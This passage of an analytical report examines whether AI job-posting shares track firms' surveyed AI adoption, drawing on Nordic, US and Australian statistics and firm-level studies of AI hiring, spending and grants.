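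The surveyed percentage gives small and large firms equal weight. In Sweden in 2025, 30.8% of firms with 10–49 employees used AI, compared with 49.6% of those with 50–249 and 71.9% of larger ones, according to Statistics Sweden's *Artificial intelligence in enterprises 2025* (2025). The figure for all firms was 35.0%, so the smallest group must make up at least 78% of them. The national percentage therefore mostly describes small firms, but large employers each place many more advertisements. If thousands of small firms start using chatbots, surveyed use will jump, but the number of AI postings may hardly change.

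The two sources also cover different employers. Statistics Sweden's *ICT usage in enterprises, 2025* (2025) leaves out finance, public administration, schools and health care, all of which advertise jobs.

### The Nordic figures side by side

The table compares surveyed AI use with the AI posting shares in PwC's 2026 edition, whose data end in 2025. The most recent survey results come from B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026) for Denmark, Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI brukes i nesten alle hjem og i fem av ti bedrifter* for Norway and Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). For earlier years, some figures come from the national statistics offices and others from Eurostat data in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, EU Reporter's *Usage of AI technologies increasing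 in EU enterprises*, Inzonex's *AI & industrial efficiency in Norway* and the business site TechRound. A dash marks a missing figure.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, firms using AI | 15.2% | 27.6% | 42% | 59% |
| Denmark, AI posting share | – | 2.1% | 3.2% | – |
| Sweden, firms using AI | 10.4% | 25.2% | 35.0% | – |
| Sweden, AI posting share | – | 2.0% | 3.1% | – |
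| Norway, firms using AI | about 10% | 21% | 28.9% | nearly 50% |
| Norway, AI posting share | 0.8–0.9% | 0.8–0.9% | 0.8–0.9% | – |
| Finland, firms using AI | 15.1% | 24% | 38% | 55% |

Finland has no row for postings because neither PwC's barometer nor Stanford's AI Index covers it. It is still a useful comparison because its firms adopted AI about as fast as Danish firms.

The share of EU firms using AI rose only from 7.7% in 2021 to 8.0% in 2023, so job postings had little growth to track. The share then rose to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025.

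### Denmark and Sweden

Denmark was ahead of Sweden on both measures in 2025, by seven percentage points in surveyed AI use and 0.1 points in AI job postings. The gap in postings is too small to be meaningful after rounding.

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Danish firms using AI and the AI posting share both rose by 52%. This match depends on the data version, and it disappears with PwC's original figure for 2024.

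In Sweden, AI postings seem to have lagged firms' surveyed AI use by about a year. Surveyed use more than doubled in 2024, the largest percentage-point increase in the EU that year, while PwC's count of AI postings stayed at about 26,000. In 2025, use grew more slowly, by just under ten percentage points, and AI postings rose by 65%. TechSverige's counts from the public register follow the same pattern.

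One explanation is delay, since a firm might start with a few chatbot accounts and only later rewrite its job descriptions or look for specialists. It is also plausible that postings come before adoption. Among the Swedish firms that considered AI in 2025 and decided against it, 74.7% gave lack of expertise as a reason, and some of them may advertise for that expertise before they use any AI.

What firms use AI for could also explain the timing. Statistics Sweden reports the percentage of AI-using firms that use it for each purpose. Multiplying that percentage by the share of firms using AI gives the share of all firms using it for that purpose.

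| Sweden | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI for marketing or sales | 2.9% | 10.1% | 14.6% |
| Firms using AI in production or service processes | 3.2% | 4.7% | 9.2% |
| AI postings (PwC, 2026 edition) | 26,000 | 26,000 | 43,000 |

Marketing accounted for much of the 2024 surge in AI use, and a firm can write advertising copy with a purchased tool and its existing staff. The use of AI in production, which is more likely to need new skills, nearly doubled in 2025, when postings rose. This is consistent with postings reflecting deeper uses of AI, but with only three years of data, many other series would fit the postings equally well.

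### Why did Norwegian postings stay flat?

Norwegian firms use AI more than the EU average, and Norway's population used it more than any other in Europe in 2025, according to Eurostat figures that Teknisk Ukeblad cites. Yet Norway's AI posting share was about a quarter of Denmark's. The number of AI postings in Norway fell until 2024 and recovered only to 3,400 in 2025.

Much of the growth in use came from tools that need no specialists. Science Norway's *The use of artificial intelligence has doubled since last year* reports that 4% of Norwegian firms analysed text with AI in both 2021 and 2023, and 15% in 2024. That 11-point increase is about the same as the increase in AI use of any kind. But Danish and Swedish firms were buying the same tools, and AI postings rose there. Tools that need no specialists can explain why postings lag behind use in general, but not why Norway differs from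 its neighbours.

The steady total also combines two opposite movements. PwC divides AI postings into user jobs, which require AI literacy or applied skills, and developer jobs, which require advanced skills. In 2025 user jobs grew by 464, or 17.7%, while developer jobs fell by 123, or 25.7%. Those changes imply about 3,090 user jobs and 360 developer jobs in 2025, so about nine in ten AI postings were for user jobs. PwC interprets the growth in user jobs as renewed demand for AI adoption, but some of it reflects the general recovery in hiring. The postings that PwC could sort by AI exposure rose from about 295,000 to 326,000, or roughly 10%, about as fast as AI postings.

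*IT-bransjen bruker mest KI og krymper mest* (Sadana, 2026), an opinion piece in a Norwegian technology newspaper, points out that information and communication has the highest AI use of any Norwegian industry and was the only one to lose employees in 2025. In PwC's data, technology, media and telecoms has the highest share of AI postings. If that sector places fewer advertisements, the national share of AI postings can stay flat while AI use spreads in other industries.

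In a hypothetical example, technology firms place 10% of all job advertisements and 4% of theirs mention AI, compared with 0.5% elsewhere, so the national share is 0.85%. If technology firms' part of all advertisements falls to 7% and 4% of theirs still mention AI, the other industries must raise their AI share by about a fifth, to 0.61%, to keep the national share at 0.85%. Falling employment in the technology industry doesn't prove that it advertised less, but a change in the industry mix can operate alongside the other mechanisms.

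The explanation with the most direct evidence is that Lightcast's data missed the rise in AI vacancies that Norway's committee on skill needs found for 2024. The sector mix in PwC's Norwegian data is also hard to believe. Energy, utilities and resources account for 18.4% of postings, the largest share of any sector, and government and the public sector for 2.2%, although the state and the municipalities employ a large number of Norwegians. PwC may have classified public hospitals and schools elsewhere.

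Poor coverage would also explain why Norway looks so different from Sweden and Denmark even though its firms do not behave so differently. But the committee's series ends in 2024, so there is no independent count for 2025. Even in the committee's data, AI terms appeared in vacancies for less than 1% of positions, while 21% of firms used AI. Norway's low level of AI postings is therefore probably real, but the flat trend from 2023 to 2024 probably reflects poor coverage.

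### The United States and the reworded question

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, so its data should show turning points that a yearly survey would miss. But the Bureau reworded its AI question in late 2025, so figures from before and after the change can't be compared directly. With the old question, 10% of businesses reported using AI in 2025. With the new, broader one, between 17% and 20% did from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

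Some of the jump from 10% to 17% could be real growth. The new series moved by no more than three points in about four and a half months. If all of that was steady growth, the same pace would have added at most about four points between mid-2025 and mid-December. The new wording would then account for at least three of the seven points, and probably more. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to have risen by about 70% within months, which might suggest that postings had stopped tracking it.

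Within the old series, the comparison between postings and surveyed AI use is weak, because the AI Index's US posting shares for 2024 and 2025 come from two editions with different skill lists. A fair test would compare changes by industry in the fortnightly survey up to November 2025 with those in a posting series from a single data version.

The American and European percentages are not comparable either. The Census Bureau includes firms with fewer than ten employees, which Eurostat leaves out and which use AI less. The gap between the American figure of 17–20% and Denmark's 42% therefore partly reflects which firms each survey covers.

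### Breaks in the European yardstick

European surveys have had no single break like the American one, but their content does change. One of the eight items in the Norwegian table for 2021–2025 is generating written or spoken language. The corresponding item in the Finnish questionnaire for 2026 includes program code, according to Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026). The difference may only be in the labelling. If Eurostat did widen the item, a firm whose only AI is a coding assistant would count as a user in 2026 but might not have in 2025.

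Adding code to the list of AI uses can only raise the share of firms that use at least one item. The effect is probably small, because few firms use AI for code and for nothing else on the list. It can't explain much of the 17-point rises in Denmark and Finland in 2026, or the rise of almost 20 points in Norway, where use had been growing by about 10 points a year.

In its 2026 release, Tilastokeskus found that 96% of firms in publishing, telecommunications and IT services used AI, compared with 79% in professional and technical services and 32% in construction. Finland adopted a new industry classification with that release, so comparisons with earlier percentages by industry may cover different groups of firms.

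Statistics Sweden asked about AI four times between 2021 and 2025, but not in 2022. PwC's older Swedish series peaked that year, so there is no survey figure to check the peak against.

Surveys that ask different questions in the same year produce even larger gaps. In 2025 NHO, Norway's main employers' organisation, asked 4,294 businesses whether they use AI today, and 55% said yes after weighting, compared with 28.9% in the official statistics. Nearly a third of NHO's respondents had no employees, which should have lowered its result, since small firms use AI less in the official data. The simple question probably raised it, because a manager who has tried ChatGPT can answer yes without having to find that use on a list of technologies. Firms interested in AI may also have been more willing to respond. Estimates of growth differ too. A report for several of NHO's member associations found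 that use had more than doubled in two years, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *More Norwegian businesses use AI*, while the official figure roughly tripled.

Firms' use of AI can also be limited. Only 27% of Finnish firms had written instructions or guidelines for AI in 2026, about half the share that used it. A measure that counts any use will rise fastest when many firms begin to experiment with AI, which is when they have the least reason to recruit for it.

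### Why a high correlation proves little

From 2023 to 2025, Swedish AI postings correlated at 0.80 with surveyed AI use in Sweden. They correlated more strongly, at 0.92, with the share of Finnish firms using AI. Finnish firms do not determine what Swedish employers write in advertisements; the two series correlate because both ended the period higher than they began.

Any two series with upward trends will rise together. Suppose two unrelated quantities each rise by 10 points a year, with random deviations of about 3 points. Over four years their correlation will typically be about 0.95. Comparing year-to-year changes instead removes the shared trend, and the correlation between the remaining deviations is zero on average.

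Comparing yearly changes is therefore a stronger test, and in Sweden the changes don't match, since AI use grew most in the year when postings stood still. But four annual surveys give at most three yearly changes, and a correlation across three observations must exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Neither a match nor a mismatch in one country is therefore enough to settle whether postings and use rise together.

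Data from more countries would help, because an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 requires about 29 independent observations, close to one change for each of the 27 EU members. But measurement must not have changed more in some countries than in others. The AI Index's 2026 edition probably fails this condition, because Lightcast's new tagging model may have inflated Spain's posting share. According to EU Reporter, Spain had one of the smallest increases in surveyed use in 2024, at 2.1 points. The posting and survey figures cover different years, but a correlation across countries would treat Spain's posting share as evidence about Spanish firms when it may mostly reflect the new tagging model.

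Matching turning points are stronger evidence of a link than matching trends. If AI postings fell for a year and surveyed use fell or stalled at the same time, a shared upward trend could not explain it. The Nordic data don't allow this test, because surveyed use has risen in every round since 2023.

Comparing industries avoids the problem of trends over time. The three industries that can be matched between the Finnish data and the AI Index rank in the same order by AI use in Finland in 2026 as by AI posting share in the United States.

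| Industry | Finnish firms using AI, 2026 | AI share of US postings, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 96% | 13.2% |
| Professional and technical services | 79% | 6.5% |
| Transport and warehousing | 36% | 1.3% |

Both measures rank the three industries in the same order, but postings seem to exaggerate the differences between them. AI use is 2.7 times as common in information and communication as in transport, while the AI share of postings is about ten times as high. This may be because postings reflect how much AI work a firm does, not only whether it does any. When 96% of firms in an industry already use AI, the surveyed share can hardly rise further, while the posting share can. Three industries in two countries are only an illustration, and the ranking would probably look similar for any measure of computer work.

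### LinkedIn's hiring index

The OECD.AI website publishes a relative AI hiring index from LinkedIn data, which is the growth in hiring of people with AI skills minus the growth in all hiring on the platform. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, asked whether the index could show that AI hiring reduces employment. They did not test whether it tracks firms' use of AI, but their argument also applies to AI posting shares.

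The index has one equation and hides both of its parts. A value of +8 could mean that AI hiring grew by 8% while total hiring stood still, or that AI hiring stood still while total hiring fell by 8%. LinkedIn's users see only the difference. In the formal version, R is the index, g is employment growth and H is the growth of all hiring. AI hiring responds to total hiring with strength γ, and u is the part of its growth that total hiring does not explain. The effect of u on employment, which the researcher wants to know, is δ. Everything else that moves employment is η. A regression of g on R then gives

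β = [(γ − 1)·Cov(H, g) + δ·Var(u) + Cov(u, η)] / Var(R)

Only the middle term contains the effect. Suppose δ is zero and γ is 0.6, so that AI hiring grows by 6% when all hiring grows by 10%. In a good year the index falls by 4 points and employment rises, and in a bad year the reverse happens. The regression therefore links a rising index to falling employment, even though δ is zero. The last term covers shocks that hit AI hiring and employment together, such as the cooling of European technology hiring in 2022 and 2023. Bertamini and colleagues prove that every value of δ is compatible with the published data. More years of data or adjustments for fixed differences between countries don't help, because each adds another unknown.

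If the provider also published total hiring, researchers could measure γ and remove the first term, but the error from common shocks would remain. If the two errors had been offsetting each other, removing only the first could make the estimate less accurate.

An AI posting share has the same structure, since its growth is the growth of AI postings minus the growth of all postings. A researcher who regresses surveyed use on the posting share faces the same three terms. But PwC also publishes the number of AI postings, so readers can work out the total and check why the share changed, which LinkedIn's index doesn't allow. In Sweden in 2025, AI postings grew by 65% and all postings by 8.3%, so the share rose because AI postings grew. In Norway both grew by about a tenth and the share stayed the same.

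Bertamini and colleagues ran the regression anyway, for 24 European countries from 2019 to 2024. They report the change in employment growth, in percentage points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the measure.

| Measure | Estimate | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn hiring index | −0.47 (95% interval −0.97 to +0.02) | Smallest detectable effect is 0.86 to 2.13 |
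| The same without Türkiye | −0.35 | |
| The same without Estonia | −0.73 | |
| Annual change in AI talent as a share of LinkedIn members | +0.02 | 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.47 |
| Share of firms using AI | −0.44 | 13% chance of detecting an effect of 0.47 |

The main estimate is fragile. Its p-value ranges from 0.037 to 0.25 depending on the statistical method, and most of the information comes from one or two countries. The smallest effect the design could reliably detect is 1.8 to 4.5 times the estimate. In a second dataset, covering 26 countries from 2021 to 2025, the association disappeared when the researchers excluded 2021, the year Eurostat's labour force survey changed. The result in the first dataset held without that year.

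The row for firms using AI is the only one with official adoption data, but its result is nearly uninformative because, with 96 observations, the test had only a 13% chance of detecting an effect of the size in question. Neither this measure nor the LinkedIn index, tested on the same observations, showed a detectable effect. These results are not evidence that AI use has no effect on employment, or that the index and surveyed use disagree.

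Bertamini and colleagues also had two downloads of LinkedIn's index, which had a correlation of only 0.45 across the same 208 combinations of country and year. The index was positive in 200 cases in one download and 119 in the other. They found no public notice explaining the change, so the index has the same problem with data versions as Lightcast's postings, with less documentation.

Their newer download does allow one comparison of turning points. Because the index measures growth, it should be compared with the yearly change in surveyed use. Across 27 European countries, the index's median was between −1.3 and −4.9 in 2021, 2022 and 2023, then rose to 6.8 in 2024 and 8.0 in 2025. The share of EU firms using AI rose by 0.3 percentage points between 2021 and 2023, then by 5.5 points in 2024 and 6.5 in 2025. Both measures turned upwards in 2024, and the upturn in the index appears in both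 downloads. This is better evidence of a link than a shared trend would be, but it rests on a single turning point. The hiring slump of 2022 and 2023 could also have pushed the index down regardless of how much firms used AI. Sweden doesn't fit the pattern, because the LinkedIn ratio in the AI Index fell there in 2025 while surveyed use and AI postings both rose.

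## Do the firms that advertise AI jobs also use AI?

Each Nordic country has only a few annual figures for AI use, but thousands of firms to compare. If AI postings track adoption, the firms that advertise AI jobs should mostly be the firms that use AI. Two percentages would settle this, the share of AI-using firms that advertise AI jobs and the share of advertisers that use AI. If the first is low, postings miss most adoption, and if the second is low, many postings come from firms that don't use AI. The main firm-level studies for the United States, Sweden and Denmark report neither percentage, although one Swedish study provides enough information for a rough estimate.

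### Inferring adoption from hiring

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that job advertisements can be treated as evidence of AI adoption, because an establishment that adopts AI leaves "footprints" when it hires people who specialise in work such as machine translation or image recognition. They looked for these footprints in nearly all US online vacancies for 2007 and from 2010 to October 2018, which Burning Glass Technologies (now Lightcast) collected from about 40,000 job boards and company websites.

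An AI vacancy in their study names at least one of 33 skills, nearly all of them technical, such as neural networks, random forests and Keras, a programming library for deep learning. They define an establishment as all the vacancies of one firm in one local labour market. They leave out information companies and professional and business services because these sectors sell AI, and the study is about the firms that use it.

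Acemoglu and colleagues had no data on whether any establishment used AI, so they calculated each establishment's AI exposure by averaging the scores of the occupations it advertised in 2010–2012. They tried three sets of scores. The first, by Edward Felten and colleagues, used online workers' ratings of how relevant recent advances in AI were to the abilities each occupation needs. The second, by Michael Webb, measured the overlap between AI patents and job descriptions. The third, by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, used ratings of how suitable each task was for machine learning.

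With Felten's scores, an establishment with one standard deviation more exposure (roughly the gap between finance and mining) increased its AI vacancies by about 16% more between 2010–2012 and 2016–2018. The estimate was 9% after adjusting for industry and 17% when comparing establishments within the same firm. The link was weaker with Webb's scores and disappeared in some versions, and with Brynjolfsson's scores it turned negative after adjusting for industry. Even Felten's scores accounted for only 2.6% of the variation in AI vacancy growth, so exposure is a poor guide to which establishments will advertise AI jobs.

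To get from vacancies to use, Acemoglu and colleagues rely on an assumption in their model. They write an establishment's AI services for a task as

a = min(k, ℓ)

where k is the AI software or machinery that it buys from outside and ℓ is the number of AI workers it employs to run it, in matching units. The smaller of the two sets the limit. An establishment that wants to double its use of AI must therefore double its AI staff, and one that buys software but employs no AI specialists gets nothing from it. Under this assumption, vacancies for AI workers are a good stand-in for use.

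That was a reasonable description of machine learning in 2015, when a firm usually needed data scientists to train a model on its own data. It doesn't fit an accounting firm that gives its staff a chatbot. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that vacancies will also understate AI use if establishments can use outside AI workers in place of their own.

They also found that exposed establishments changed the skills they asked for in jobs unrelated to AI. With one standard deviation more exposure, mentions of skills that an establishment used to list fell by a further 0.83 per vacancy, compared with an average fall of 4.70. Mentions of other skills rose by a further 0.95, compared with an average rise of 6.30. This makes it more plausible that the work itself was changing. But the additional rise disappears in comparisons within the same firm, and all this evidence again comes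 from advertisements.

The study's best-known finding is that with one standard deviation more exposure, an establishment's vacancies for non-AI jobs grew by about 14% less, or 5% less in comparisons within the same firm. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that AI was replacing some tasks. They also report that establishments with faster growth in AI vacancies increased their other hiring. Adopters therefore appear to hire more people if adoption is measured by AI vacancies, but fewer if it is measured by exposure. Without a record of actual use, it is hard to say which measure is closer to adoption.

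### Swedish advertisements matched to AI spending

*Artificial Intelligence, Hiring and Employment* (Engberg, Hellsten and colleagues, 2024) applies the same method to every advertisement in Platsbanken from 2014 to 2022, an average of 448,000 jobs a year. It calculates each establishment's exposure from its employees' occupations, as recorded in Sweden's population registers, rather than from its past advertisements. It compares hiring in 2014–2016 with hiring in 2019–2022.

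Among establishments in the same firm, those with one standard deviation more exposure saw their AI vacancies grow by 27% more, their non-AI vacancies by 23% more and their employment by 5% more. The AI result agrees with the American one, but the non-AI result has the opposite sign. Engberg and colleagues suggest that Swedish employers use AI to support their staff, not to replace them. They also point out that Lightcast's data overrepresent large firms and highly skilled jobs, so the choice of data may explain part of the difference.

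The 27% figure needs some care because many establishments advertised no AI jobs in either period, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Both studies therefore use the inverse hyperbolic sine, a transformation that works for zeros but treats a move from no AI vacancies to one as equal to a rise of about 140% in an establishment that already has many. The estimate also gives more weight to large establishments. Among establishments with fewer than eight employees, the link between exposure and AI hiring was practically zero.

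The list of AI terms is also broad. Engberg and colleagues combined three earlier lists, which include "office automation", "automated testing", "data mining" and "robot", so a software tester could count as an AI hire.

Engberg and colleagues linked job advertisements to Statistics Sweden's survey of IT use in firms for 2019 and 2021, which covers all firms with at least 200 employees and a sample of those with ten or more. They count a firm as an AI user if it reported any spending on AI. In an appendix table, they report that firms that spent money on their own AI work were much more likely to post an AI vacancy than those that did not (an estimate of 0.92), as were firms that bought AI services from others (0.90). Both estimates are highly significant.

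These probit coefficients cannot be read as percentages, but we can convert them if we know how often firms without AI spending post AI jobs. Engberg and colleagues do not give that number, so the next table shows results for three assumed values. It uses the coefficient for firms' own AI work and the 5.2% of firms in the linked data that reported such spending.

| Firms without AI spending that post AI jobs (assumed) | Firms with AI spending that post AI jobs | AI-posting firms that have AI spending |
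|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 30% |
| 5% | 23% | 20% |
| 10% | 36% | 16% |

In all three cases, most AI users post no AI jobs, and most firms that post AI jobs report no AI spending of their own. The second result holds despite the strong link between using AI and posting AI jobs because few firms had any AI spending. There are 18 non-users for every user, so even if a user is five times as likely to post as a non-user, most of the firms that post would still be non-users.

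The calculation is rough. Firms can use free tools, or buy AI from a supplier, without recording any internal spending, so some of the apparent false alarms may be real users. The model may also overstate the link, because it adjusts for productivity, capital, education and exposure to other software, but apparently not for the number of employees. Large firms are more likely to spend something on AI and, because they place more advertisements, more likely to have one that mentions AI. Most importantly, AI use has since spread from a small minority of Swedish firms to more than a third. With many more users, a larger share of the firms that post AI jobs must be users, even if postings have become no better at identifying them.

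Engberg and colleagues also found in the survey that firms with more exposed staff were more likely to spend money on AI, and this holds for smaller as well as larger firms. Since small establishments didn't advertise more AI jobs, the researchers conclude that small firms adopt AI but rely more on outside suppliers.

Small firms may well use AI without advertising for it, but the survey does not show that they buy it from suppliers instead. The smaller firms in the survey have 10 to 36 employees, while the small establishments in the analysis of advertisements have fewer than eight. Among the smaller surveyed firms, exposure predicts spending on their own AI work (0.59) and on outside services (0.60) almost equally well. In the linked data as a whole, only 2.5% of firms bought outside AI services, about half as many as spent money on their own AI work.

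### What Swedish firms did after an AI grant

A grant programme shows the order of events better than a comparison of exposed and unexposed firms. In 2019 and 2020, Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, offered small and medium-sized firms up to 500,000 kronor for their first AI project. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs*, Hellsten, Khanna and colleagues (2025) followed 53 private firms that won a grant and 137 unsuccessful applicants up to 2024. They weighted the unsuccessful applicants to match the winners' earlier record.

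Five years after the award, winners were 24 percentage points more likely than the comparison firms to post any job in Platsbanken in a year, and 19 points more likely to advertise in an AI occupation. Hellsten and colleagues define AI occupations as those that together account for 90% of Swedish AI vacancies. The increase was gradual. The five-year estimates come only from firms that won in 2019, and the estimates for earlier years are imprecise.

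Hellsten and colleagues found no detectable change in the number of people the winners employed. They attribute this to winners looking for skilled people and not finding them. An AI posting may therefore reflect a failed attempt to hire.

Winners also spent more on outside AI services after the award. Hellsten and colleagues infer that firms bought these services first and tried to recruit their own experts later. If that order is common, AI postings in Sweden could trail AI use by several years. This fits the national figures, in which AI use jumped in 2024 and postings a year later, but the two jumps may have different causes. Winning a grant also does not prove that a firm used AI, and some winners may have recruited simply because they had more money.

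In the year before they applied, 23% of the winning applicants and 29% of the others posted a job of any kind in Platsbanken. Nearly three quarters of the applicants therefore posted no jobs there while they were planning an AI project. Some may have advertised elsewhere, since private employers do not have to use the register. But most small firms recruit rarely, so a count of postings would miss their AI projects however well the postings were tagged.

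### Danish advertisements and IT budgets

In *Digital skill adoption and employment dynamics*, Jensen and Schneider (2026) linked about 450,000 Danish online job advertisements from 2008 to 2019 to registers of firms and their employees. Their sample was 7,779 private firms outside the IT industry that each averaged more than 20 employees.

Jensen and Schneider trained language models on hand-labelled advertisements. The models pick out phrases that describe skills, identify the digital ones and sort those into eight groups. One group, "Data science & AI", covers big data and statistical programs such as R and Stata as well as AI. An advertisement for an economist who knows Stata would fall into it, so it measures analytical skills more than AI.

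One check compared job advertisements with a survey of IT spending, which covered a quarter of the observations. Firms that spent the largest share of their sales on IT were nearly 60% more likely to ask for digital skills than those that spent the smallest share, and more than twice as likely to ask for data science and AI skills. This is good evidence that advertisements reflect investment in IT, but weaker evidence that they reflect AI use, because a firm can spend heavily on servers and accounting software without using AI.

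Jensen and Schneider also found that when the share of a firm's advertisements mentioning digital skills rose by 10 percentage points, its employment was 0.2% higher in the same year and 0.6% higher the next. A 10-point change is small for most of these firms, because the average firm posted about five jobs a year, and at that number one advertisement moves the share by 20 points. Yearly changes at a single firm are therefore mostly noise, and the effect appears only in averages over thousands of firms.

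Jensen and Schneider do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Their data end in 2019, before AI use took off. At that time, Danish firms were using AI mainly to make predictions, not to generate text.

### A few employers place most AI advertisements

Indeed Hiring Lab counts a US firm as an AI adopter if at least one of its postings on Indeed mentions AI. The share of hiring firms that meet this definition rose from about 2% in 2018 to 5.7% in November 2025. Liu and Webber found almost the same share, 5.5%, in Lightcast's postings for 2025.

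Indeed's definition assumes that firms advertising AI jobs use AI, which a study of adoption would have to show. Its 5.7% figure does, however, limit the share of AI users that could be advertising such jobs. At the end of 2025, about 17% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Even if every firm with an AI posting used AI, only about a third of AI users could have had one (5.7 divided by 17). The true share is probably lower, because Indeed counts only firms that are recruiting, and some firms with AI postings don't use AI. It would be higher if many AI users advertise only on other sites.

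The firms that advertise AI jobs are mostly those with a lot of vacancies. Indeed found an AI posting at 1.3% of the firms in the bottom third by number of postings, at 11.1% of those in the top third and at 49.9% of the top 1%. Some of this gap arises because a firm with more advertisements has more chances to mention AI in at least one. If each advertisement at every firm had a 2% chance of mentioning AI, a firm with one advertisement would have a 2% chance of counting as an adopter and a firm with 35 would have a 51% chance.

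Indeed found that almost 90% of all AI postings in 2025 came from 1% of firms. Among firms with at least one AI posting, the average share of postings that mentioned AI was more than 40%, up from 25% in 2018. This average gives every firm equal weight, so it can be much higher than the share of all these firms' postings that mention AI. In a hypothetical group of 100 such firms, 35 post a single job that mentions AI, and 65 post 1,000 jobs each, of which 100 mention it. The average share across firms is 41.5%, but only about 10% of the group's postings mention AI.

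In Australia, Indeed Hiring Lab found that 8.5% of employers had AI postings in early 2026, up from 5.8% a year earlier. The 1% of employers with the most AI postings placed nearly two thirds of all AI postings. These were not simply the biggest recruiters. Among the 1% of employers with the most postings of all kinds, 6.0% of postings mentioned AI, compared with 6.7% among the top fifth and just over 3% among the bottom two fifths.

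Indeed compares these figures with the Australian government's survey of businesses, which reports AI adoption at 78% of firms with 200 to 500 employees. That total is made up of 42% that already used AI, 26% that were still introducing it and 10% that only intended to. Surveys can therefore count plans as adoption, so a comparison with postings has to start from the firms that report actual use.

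National counts are fragile because AI postings are concentrated among a few employers. PwC counted 3,400 AI postings in Norway in 2025. If one large employer that already advertises AI jobs added a sentence about AI to the template for 340 other advertisements, the national figure would rise by 10%, but the number of employers advertising AI jobs would not change. Conversely, hundreds of small firms could start to use AI and place only one AI advertisement between them.

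### Using AI without advertising for it

A firm can use AI without advertising AI jobs, or advertise them without using AI. The table shows some typical cases. A developer posting is for someone who will build or adapt AI systems, and a user posting is for someone who will use AI tools in another kind of job.

| What the firm does | Does it use AI? | Developer posting | User posting |
|---|---|---|---|
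| Recruits specialists to build its first AI system | Not yet | Yes | No |
| Buys a chatbot and trains its staff | Yes | No | No |
| Replaces someone who leaves and asks for experience with the chatbot | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pays a consultancy to build a system | Yes | At the consultancy | No |
| Automates work with AI and stops recruiting | Yes | No | No |
| Advertises for an AI specialist and finds nobody | No | Yes | No |

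Training staff is probably the most common way to adopt AI without advertising AI jobs, since firms that answered the New York Fed's surveys said they intended to rely on it. Jensen and Schneider say their vacancy measure misses retraining and might also miss software licences bought for existing staff. They expect this to make their estimated effects too small, because firms that went digital without advertising related jobs are counted as firms that did not.

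When a firm hires a consultancy or buys software, the vacancies for building the system appear at the supplier. Acemoglu and colleagues left suppliers out of their analysis for this reason. PwC's national counts include them, so a rise in AI postings at Swedish consultancies could reflect adoption by their clients. The counts capture such adoption only if the supplier recruits in the same country. If a Danish municipality buys Microsoft's Copilot, Denmark gains users but few developer postings, because most of the engineers who build Copilot work elsewhere.

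Magrini warns that AI skills could also become too ordinary to mention. The history of office software only partly supports this. Word, Excel and business planning systems were still among the digital skills that Danish employers asked for most between 2008 and 2019, long after most offices had adopted them, so employers do not necessarily stop listing a skill once everyone has it. But the share of Danish advertisements that asked for any digital skill stayed close to 60% throughout that period, while firms kept buying new technology. AI postings could also level off at a high share and stop tracking further adoption.

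Job postings can't show AI adoption at all in a firm with a hiring freeze, because the firm isn't advertising any jobs. AI itself may be causing some of these freezes. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses 34.8 million US postings from 1,784 listed companies between January 2022 and July 2026 to test whether companies more exposed to AI agents later advertised fewer jobs.

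A company counts as exposed to AI agents if its shares tend to rise, relative to the market, in weeks when agent use grows quickly. Agent use here means the amount of text that AI models processed for agents through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. Job postings at a company with one standard deviation more exposure grew by 2.1% less over the next six months and by 3.2% less over nine. The difference was 4.7% in the six months after Anthropic released a much more capable version of its coding agent, Claude Code, in September 2025.

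Borri and colleagues then separated postings that expect the worker to use AI tools from the rest. After the release, the postings that mention AI tools changed little, while the others grew by 5.2% less at more exposed companies. The AI share of postings therefore rises at these companies even though they are not looking for more people with AI skills. If the share starts at 2.3%, a 5.2% fall in the other postings raises it to 2.42%.

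Borri and colleagues' exposure measure does not show that any of these companies use agents. When they tested it against annual and quarterly reports, companies with one standard deviation more exposure were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in the following six months. That difference is about a quarter of the 5.5% average, but exposure explained less than 1% of the variation between companies. Investors may simply expect these companies to need fewer workers.

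Firms also advertise AI jobs before they use AI, because a firm that plans to build a system must first find developers. Some of the Swedish firms that rejected AI because they lacked expertise may now be advertising for it. The grant winners' unfilled vacancies suggest that finding developers can take a long time.

These gaps matter for research that sorts firms into adopters and non-adopters by their advertisements. Mason, Chen and Evans (2024), in *AI Adoption and Firm Demand for Workers and Skills*, studied 3,539 Australian firms and labelled the 258 that had posted an AI job between 2016 and 2019 as adopters. The adopters' other postings then grew faster than those of the remaining firms. The study did not check whether any of the firms used AI. Firms that adopted AI by training staff or buying software went into the comparison group, as did firms that stopped recruiting because of AI.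 Because the label picks out adopters that recruit, the faster growth in their postings is not surprising.

Mason and colleagues could also identify the employer in only 22% of their advertisements, so a firm whose only AI advertisement was among the other 78% would count as a non-adopter. Their tagging was more careful than most. An advertisement had to contain one specific AI term or two general ones, and they moved words such as "boosting" and "torch" to the general list after finding that they produced many false matches.

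### Which postings should follow adoption?

A firm that builds its own AI needs developers before the system exists, so developer postings should come before use, or rise with it as the firm extends the system. Firms that buy finished tools may never post a developer job. User postings should follow adoption, because a manager who asks for experience with Copilot usually works somewhere that already has it or is about to get it. The delay depends on how often the firm has a vacancy.

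Indeed's Australian data fit this division. AI appears in 43% of postings in software development and in data and analytics, where many of the jobs involve building or training AI. It also appears in 17% of marketing postings and 16% of legal postings, where Indeed Hiring Lab says it typically refers to using existing tools in daily work.

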